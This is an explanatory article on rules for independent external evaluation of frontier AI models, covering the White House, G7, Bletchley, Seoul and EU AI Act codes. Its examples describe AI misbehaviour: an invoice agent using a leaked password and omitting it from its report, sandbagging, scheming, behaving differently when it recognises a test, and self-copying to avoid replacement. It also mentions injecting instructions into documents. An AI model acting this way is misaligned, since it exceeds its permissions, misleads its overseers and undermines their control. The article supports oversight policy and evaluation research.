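# Rules requiring independent external evaluation of frontier AI models

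## What outside evaluation is and what it can examine

Independent external evaluation of frontier AI means that people outside an AI company test its most capable models, or inspect how the company assesses and controls them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Legislators usually define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, governments and these companies have written promises, codes and statutes that give outsiders some part in checking the companies' work.

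Without outside evaluation, a developer judges its own product. At a workshop that Princeton CITP wrote up, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues attribute the problem to incentives. A company that must decide whether its model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Even an honest team can talk itself out of its doubts if it is close-knit. Brundage and colleagues also point to pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then fixed, though it is harder to know how much outside evaluators miss.

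Outsiders also start with less knowledge and less equipment. Estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss required infrastructure that few organisations outside the large laboratories have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) recounts that the company therefore asked outside experts to criticise its methods and results, and changed the final procedure in response. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise describes outside assessment as a way to confirm and supplement internal teams' work. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that the outsider choose the measures and criteria, because a company that chooses them influences the result.

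### Four things to examine

An outsider can examine four different things. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, for instance whether it can help with a cyber-attack. A safeguard evaluation is a test of whether protections such as refusals and filters hold up when someone tries to get past them. An alignment evaluation is a test of what a model is inclined to do, above all whether it acts against the intentions of its developer or user; researchers also call this a propensity evaluation. A compliance audit is a check of whether the company did what the law or its own safety framework says, a safety framework being the published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. (Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for work that can include testing models.)

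A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. A firm asks an AI agent, meaning a model that can use software tools over many steps, to check 300 supplier invoices against purchase orders and list any that don't match. The agent is allowed to read only the invoices and the order database. Forty of the orders are in a locked folder. Someone has carelessly left a manager's password in a text file among the invoices, and that password opens both the locked folder and the payment system.

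A capability evaluator directly asks the agent to do the matching, then to log in with the password, change a supplier's bank details and cover its tracks. To avoid refusals, she may use a helpful-only version, a copy of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If the agent succeeds, she knows that it can commit the fraud, but not whether the product on sale would do it for a dishonest clerk or whether any agent would use the password unasked.

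A safeguard evaluator tests the product as sold by acting as a malicious user, such as a dishonest clerk. The evaluator rephrases the request, hides instructions in the text of an invoice, and checks whether the agent refuses and whether a monitor blocks the login. In this way the evaluator measures how much effort it takes to break the protections. Some of the findings also apply to an agent acting on its own initiative, because a monitor that blocks borrowed passwords does so regardless of who decided to use them. Findings about refusal training do not carry over in the same way, because that training deals with bad requests and an agent can misbehave without receiving one.

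In the alignment evaluation, nobody asks the agent to do anything improper. It gets the ordinary instruction, works through 260 orders and reaches the locked folder. It can report that it cannot access the other forty orders, or it can use the password to finish the job. If it uses the password, it can admit this in its summary or leave it out. The evaluator repeats the run many times, changing the deadline or the wording of the rules, to measure how often the agent misbehaves in those settings. She cannot be sure that the rate would be the same in a hospital or a bank, or that the agent did not realise it was being tested.

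The compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and may never run the agent. Suppose the developer has promised in its framework that staff will test each new agent for unauthorised access and that a named executive will approve the results. The auditor asks for the test records, compares dates and interviews the executive. He can establish that the company kept its promise, but not that the test was good. A developer whose framework doesn't cover unauthorised access could pass this audit even if its agent used the password every time.

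The industry's written guidance is more developed for some of these areas than for others. A Frontier Model Forum report of April 2025 on capability assessment omits methods for judging new safeguards and for determining whether a model is aligned. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models, but leaves open, in a footnote, how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Before publishing the playbook, OpenAI had already let outside groups test GPT-5 for scheming (covertly working against its developers).

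### Why a capability result does not settle alignment

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may show while completing them. The evidence mostly suggests that a developer cannot infer one from the other. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models dangerous tools, put them under pressure, and found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behaviour. *VirtualCrime* (2026) ran models through simulated crimes and found two Claude models nearly identical in how well they executed each step but widely different in their tendency to excessive harm. When they were questioned afterwards under a sterner framing, both refused at high rates, so their refusals did not reveal the difference either.

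*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports more mixed results. It measured how well agents work out which task their user wants, where failure is less serious than acting against the user. Capability explained 43 per cent of the variation between models on one set of tasks and 50 per cent on another. A component independent of capability explained a further 39 per cent on both, though the statistical support was borderline on one of them. Stronger models did somewhat better, but finding out how well a particular model did still required measuring it. Conversely, a capability score may already partly reflect a model's inclinations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that traits such as risk aversion predictably change how well models of similar ability perform.

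If a model cannot carry out some harm even when skilled testers do everything they can to help it, the alignment question of whether it is inclined towards that harm does not matter for now. This argument is sound, but it requires an upper bound on the model's capability, and tests tend to give a lower bound. When UK AISI raised a model's budget in simulated cyber-attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI, which reports the case, advises evaluators to call such a score a lower bound.

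The argument also assumes that the model tried. A model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and whether it does depends on its inclinations. The argument must also be made separately for each harm, because some harms take much more skill than others. Designing a pathogen takes rare skill, but opening a folder with a password left in plain view takes no more skill than matching invoices, so any agent good enough for the office job is capable of that misconduct. For harms of that kind, a developer cannot argue that the model is incapable and must rely on the alignment evaluation and the safeguards.

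### Levels of access

What an evaluator can conclude depends heavily on what the company lets her see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that negotiators easily confuse: access to the model, information about it, and time. Its scale for model access starts with the public product.

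| Access to the model | What the evaluator can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Put questions to the released product, as any customer can | Guardrails hide what the model can do, usage limits keep samples small, and findings come after release |
| Black-box | Query the model before release; in generous arrangements, also query checkpoints (copies saved during training) and a helpful-only version, switch off filters and read the reasoning trace | No amount of querying covers all possible inputs, and hidden backdoors easily escape notice |
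| Grey-box | Also train the model further on chosen data, see the probabilities behind its answers and observe some of its internal activity | More of the company's design secrets are exposed, and control over the internals stays partial |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity, train it towards any chosen objective and test its filters separately | The risk that someone copies or reconstructs the model is greatest |

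A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Traces matter a good deal for alignment because an agent's summary may omit a password that appears in its trace. Companies have reason to worry about giving the access listed in the lower rows of the table. Charnock and colleagues respond that the model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface or on the premises.

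The information evaluators receive varies just as widely. At the low end, an evaluator gets only an assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the high end, an evaluator reads the full internal test reports and transcripts, learns how the company assembled its training data, and examines the design of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information suits a model whose release depends on the result.

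Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluation. With one to three weeks, evaluators mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious faults. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

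A compliance auditor also needs access to staff and working records, and can do little without them. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, from AAL-1, the best of current practice, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The nearest existing arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to internal systems, records or staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's ideal, which is access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems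 and conversations with researchers, but such a list shows only the most an evaluator might get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. The agent in the invoice case might notice that the suppliers' names sound invented and that the password is too easy to find. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's ability to tell a test from real use and its tendency to act on that recognition. The paper describes how a model may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has consequences. In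 capability tests, the model may sandbag (deliberately underperform) or use its knowledge that it is being tested to cheat.

Asking more questions through a public interface does little about this, because the model can recognise the thousandth question as a test as easily as the first. Reasoning traces help more, because the evaluator can see whether the model wrote that it suspected a test and can discount the result accordingly. But models may recognise a test without writing it down, so Li and colleagues treat awareness in the trace as a lower bound on actual awareness.

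Evaluators with access to a model's internals can detect some of what the trace leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it studied. Researchers can also alter such signals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they then got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model, but an evaluator examining an unfamiliar model does not have that knowledge.

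Evaluators can also examine records of a model's real work, which contain no test for the model to recognise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a search for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert control during the company's internal use. A model may still suspect that someone is monitoring it during real work.

It is unclear how much this should worry readers of test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one finding that reasoning models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

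### Five questions for any rule

The word "independent" or "evaluation" in a rule settles very little, so it helps to put the same questions to each one.

1. Is it binding? Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. A voluntary promise leaves that as it is, and so does a duty that nobody enforces.

2. Who counts as independent? Ownership and fees are the obvious tests, and the EU has its own legal definition. Softer ties count too: METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed free use of their products and close personal relationships between some of its staff and theirs.

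3. What does the evaluator examine: capabilities, safeguards, alignment or compliance? A rule can require an outside check every year and never require anyone to run a model.

4. With what access? This takes in the version of the model, the records, the time allowed, and who decides which employees the evaluator may speak to.

5. What follows from the result? A bad finding might delay a release or go to a regulator, or it might stay in a drawer. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing their research.

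## Voluntary promises of outside testing, 2023 and 2024

The earliest rules were promises that companies made to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to accept the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first commitment was "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The companies promised to develop a detailed red-teaming programme, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for all major releases within scope.

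Nobody defined "independent", and the companies did not say what access an expert would get or for how long. A company that paid a biologist to suggest test questions could fairly claim to have drawn on an independent expert, even if she never used the unreleased model. The companies promised more on publication, saying they would accompany each significant new release within scope with a report on the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

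The July 2023 commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this let a company release a model as strong as its best rival's without any outside testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight companies that joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The version for the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model stronger than the company's own previous best. Under this version, companies also need to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification the July version lacked.

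Those risks were chemical, biological and radiological weapons, cyber-attacks, the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems, the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves", and societal harms such as discrimination. The White House called the package a first step towards binding obligations in the July 2023 preamble, and the companies said they intended to keep to it until regulations on the same issues came into force.

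### The Hiroshima code and the executive order

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. They called on developers to identify and reduce risks by "employing diverse internal and independent external testing measures". Under the code, testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a model's life, especially before release. On paper this is firmer than the White House wording, because it calls for the testing itself to be independent and sets a rough timetable.

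But the code is voluntary guidance, and it had no list of signatories when the G7 issued it. Developers are to follow it "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", so each developer judges how much testing that requires. Its list of risks repeats most of Washington's and adds nuclear weapons, threats to democratic values and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It also expands the entry on self-copying to include models "training other models".

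The G7 asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects policy data, to develop ways of monitoring voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Under the resulting scheme, organisations report on their own practices. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the policy research group CAIDP, lists the first public reports in April 2025. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a preparatory school and several large Japanese firms.

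President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day that the G7 published its code. Unlike the code, the order was mandatory. It required developers of models above a very high training-compute threshold to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government, but it did not require them to let an outsider run those tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation left the voluntary commitments in place.

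### Bletchley and the government institutes

Three days after the Hiroshima code, governments and companies meeting at Bletchley Park in England discussed who should do the testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, records that leaders from ten countries and the European Union attended. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

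The statement gives governments a larger part than the earlier texts did. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after deployment. The tests should address potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that bear on national security, the safety of the population and serious societal harm. The companies agreed to something much vaguer. Together with the governments, they recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, but no company undertakes in the statement to hand over a model.

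In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" and said of the companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, objected in the UK press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

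The UK summit's lasting product was a pair of government testing bodies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, and the institute's first task was to prepare to evaluate the models due in 2024. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the launch of an American institute among the summit's tangible outcomes. Neither institute could do much without the companies' cooperation, which came slowly in Britain. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers had agreed during the UK summit to open their systems for testing before release. It cites Politico reporting that three of the four had yet to provide that access by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about mandatory rules, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

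In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang and colleagues say these let the institute access the companies' models directly for risk assessments. They found no evidence that any other signatory of the White House commitments had shared non-public risk information with the government.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both have continued to test models before release, as Brundage and colleagues describe. But the access that began at Bletchley and with the memoranda was voluntary, and withholding a model in 2024 broke no law in either country.

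### What the companies signed at Seoul

On the first day of the follow-up summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The group was wider than before, with one company from China and two from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

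Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds.

This is the most demanding promise in any of the four texts, and the one where an outside check would matter most, because the company sets its own thresholds, measures its own model against them and decides whether the model has crossed them.

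In paragraph I of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, companies undertake to assess risks before deployment. These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the paragraph gives independent third-party evaluators and home governments as examples of who might supply them. Paragraph I does not oblige a company to obtain outside results, and "as appropriate" lets it decide whether to consider any it has. The wording on evaluations is also weaker, since companies "will" assess risks but the assessments only "should" consider evaluations.

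In Paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A compliance audit examines the last of these, which none of the three earlier texts had raised in connection with a company's own framework. A company that involves no outsiders still fully keeps the promise if it says so.

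In the preamble to the Seoul text, the signatories affirm their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. This is a promise of outside testing in some form, but a weak one, because the companies did not say which models they would submit, at what stage, to whom, or what they would do about a bad result. Hiring one contractor to test one model would arguably fulfill it. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

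### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

Most of the risks in these texts begin with a person who wants to do harm, but a model might copy itself without anyone asking. Self-replication was on the White House list from the start, and it is also in the Hiroshima code. In both cases, the natural test is a capability evaluation. The White House entry concerns the "capacity" of models to copy themselves, so a tester would give the model a server, tell it to copy itself, and see whether it succeeds. An alignment evaluator would leave out the instruction and see whether the model tries anyway, for example after it learns that its developer plans to replace it. None of the four texts contains a promise to run this alignment test.

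The summit documents have a similar gap. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Issues of control would include a model that resists correction. In the testing statement from the same summit, participants mentioned only harmful capabilities and the resulting harms.

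At Seoul, the governments again went further than the companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that the ministers' statement highlighted capabilities that would let systems evade human oversight, and that the ministers promised to promote credible external evaluations. The companies' commitments refer to "severe risks" and let each company decide which risks count. A company could therefore include loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, or cover only weapons and hacking.

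### Which companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The companies averaged 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

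Companies did no better on outside testing than on the other commitments. Eight of the sixteen had adequate public evidence of external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the first to sign, did not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list, including self-replication. A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have done tests they never published. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

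The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. METR, which keeps count, is not disinterested, because it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, but its lists name every company and anyone can verify them. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twenty signatories, the original sixteen and four later ones, and twelve published frameworks. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen had published the kind of document they promised.

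Publishing a document called a framework requires little of a company. METR also checked the twelve documents for specific elements, three of which closely match what the companies signed at Seoul: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The table shows these three elements alongside the risks that each framework covers, according to METR.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Misalignment or loss of control among its risks |
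|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

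Six of the twelve had all three elements in December 2025. The thresholds column is slightly unfair to the other six, because the Seoul text also allows a company to define its thresholds by estimated risk or by safeguards, not only by capability. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on harms in particular areas of use, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

METR credits all twelve companies with "accountability", by which it means that they say they intend to set up internal and external oversight. Paragraph VIII could not be expected to produce much more than an intention to involve outsiders. The tables do not record whether an outside evaluator ever tested a model.

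The last column, the one relevant to alignment, shows that only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a separate risk. A few others list closely related risks: autonomous replication (Magic), advanced autonomy (Microsoft) and the automation of AI research (several companies). Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind uses the word "misalignment" for a category of risk, and it defines that category's thresholds, like all its others, as levels of capability.

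## The EU code's duty to bring in outside evaluators

Unlike the promises companies made in Seoul, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

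### What the AI Act requires

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the threshold is under review, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

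Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require the developer to let anyone else evaluate the model.

The AI Act mentions outsiders in the developer's own testing only in its preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, developers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. This one also lets the developer choose between internal and external testing, so a company that did all its testing in-house, and did it well, would comply.

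The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, according to its *Article 92* page. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, may start an evaluation when the developer's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. But the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it has to decide to evaluate that particular model, so most models could reach the market without such an evaluation.

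### What signing the code does

The Code of Practice provides for routine outside testing. Independent experts wrote it to explain how developers can comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is the only one that deals with systemic risk, while the other two cover transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary. Until a European standard exists, Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to show that they comply. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

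According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers have to report their own measures and explain why these are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A developer that has not signed might still satisfy the Commission with in-house testing alone, but it would have to explain why that is enough.

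Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and signatories can withdraw at any time.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. Meta declined to sign. The list includes nine of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments, counting xAI, but no big Chinese developer.

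Not all 21 signatories have to find an outside tester. Several are small firms, and a provider with no systemic-risk model can choose to sign the safety chapter, naming the models to which it will apply the measures. The Commission's list does not break the signatures down by chapter. The code is also used to assess companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the outside testing of eight developers with the code's clauses, including four non-signatories (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud).

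### How the clause changed between drafts

The first draft of the code appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Under a broad clause quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The drafters said this testing would make risk assessment more accurate and provide assurance to people outside the company. The Decoder pointed out that the Act itself did not require such audits.

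Other parts of the same draft weighed against requiring outside evaluators. In the text that the European Commission published, a clause covering evaluations in general lets qualified evaluators, "internal or external", carry them out. A recital adds that there is less need for comprehensive measures when a new model has the same capabilities as models already in safe use, an idea that later became an exemption.

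In the next round, Brundage approved of allowing external assessors who are not EU citizens (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A citizenship rule would have made it harder to use evaluators such as METR, which is American, and UK AISI, which is British. The final text has no such rule.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, set 16 commitments for systemic-risk models. The British trade body techUK (2025) told its members that companies releasing such models would need outside experts to evaluate them. Some industry groups called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

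*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues against the clause in detail. It says a compulsory external test goes beyond the Act, because Recital 114 lets developers choose between internal and external testing. It also argues that a mandate would occupy scarce safety staff for uncertain benefit, because the science of evaluation is young, few outsiders can assess systemic risks at the model level, and there is no settled way to tell a valid external test from a poor one. The paper also calls for less emphasis on deep access to models, and more room for bug bounties and for outside contributions to a company's internal tests.

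The legal objection is right about the Act but weaker against the code, because a company can decline to sign it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs who led the drafting describe their chapter as "a way of complying", which leaves room for other ways. Still, a company that declines can expect closer scrutiny, so the code is less optional than the word "voluntary" suggests.

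The shortage of evaluators is a better argument. The lobbying paper proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model adds to existing risks, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them itself, and a qualified assessor is available. The condition about expertise would have made the clause largely ineffective, because the largest developers have the largest internal teams. The final text requires outside evaluation and omits that condition. The other two conditions remain as exemptions, though the idea behind one of them was already in the first draft.

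### The duty in Appendix 3.5

The Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the duty in Appendix 3.5. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

The duty applies separately to each systemic risk that a developer identifies in its model. The developer must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It may have to add others, such as risks to critical infrastructure. Each risk needs an outside evaluation unless an exemption covers it, but one organisation may evaluate several risks if it has the skills.

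These evaluations are part of a full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before it puts the model on the market. The code sets no earlier deadline for the external evaluations, so a company's staff may be using a model well before any outsider sees it. The developer must repeat the assessment when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or if a stronger one is less than a month away. It can also reuse any part of the old assessment that still applies, presumably including external evaluators' work.

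Outside evaluations must meet the same technical standards as internal ones. Their results must be valid and reproducible. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as the relevant malicious users would, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

Samwald and colleagues define "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. The evaluator must also be free of the developer's control in reaching conclusions, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. This is much more than the White House or Seoul texts offered, but it doesn't settle when being paid by the developer amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator whose income comes from a single contract presumably depends on that client, while one with forty clients need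 not, and the code gives no percentage of income as a threshold. The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office, but that explanation concerns the evaluator's qualifications, which the code lists separately from independence.

To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and sound information security. If it will see commercial secrets, it must also agree to protect them.

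To protect the tests, the code also bars developers from storing or analysing what evaluators type into the model, or its responses, without the evaluators' express permission. A company that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well, and staff who looked even briefly at the logs would learn what the evaluator was testing for.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

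Appendix 2 lets a developer skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have gone on the market before the code was published or have passed the full risk assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design and behaviour, which the code assumes if the developer built it. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The first condition is easier for older models to meet, because a model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

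Next comes the comparison:

1. The developer must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.

2. The new model's scores on good lightweight benchmarks must all be equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially raise the risk.

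3. The developer must know of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or carry out everything it skipped.

The exemption sensibly keeps the few available evaluators from spending a month on each of the many small updates and cut-down versions that companies release. But the developer runs the benchmarks, picks the reference model and judges which increases are minor. A new model that passes can also become the reference for the next one, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one. The safety margin and a general instruction to read the code in light of its purpose both work against this, though the code has no rule requiring the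 developer to compare a new model with the last one an outsider tested.

### The exemption when no evaluator can be appointed

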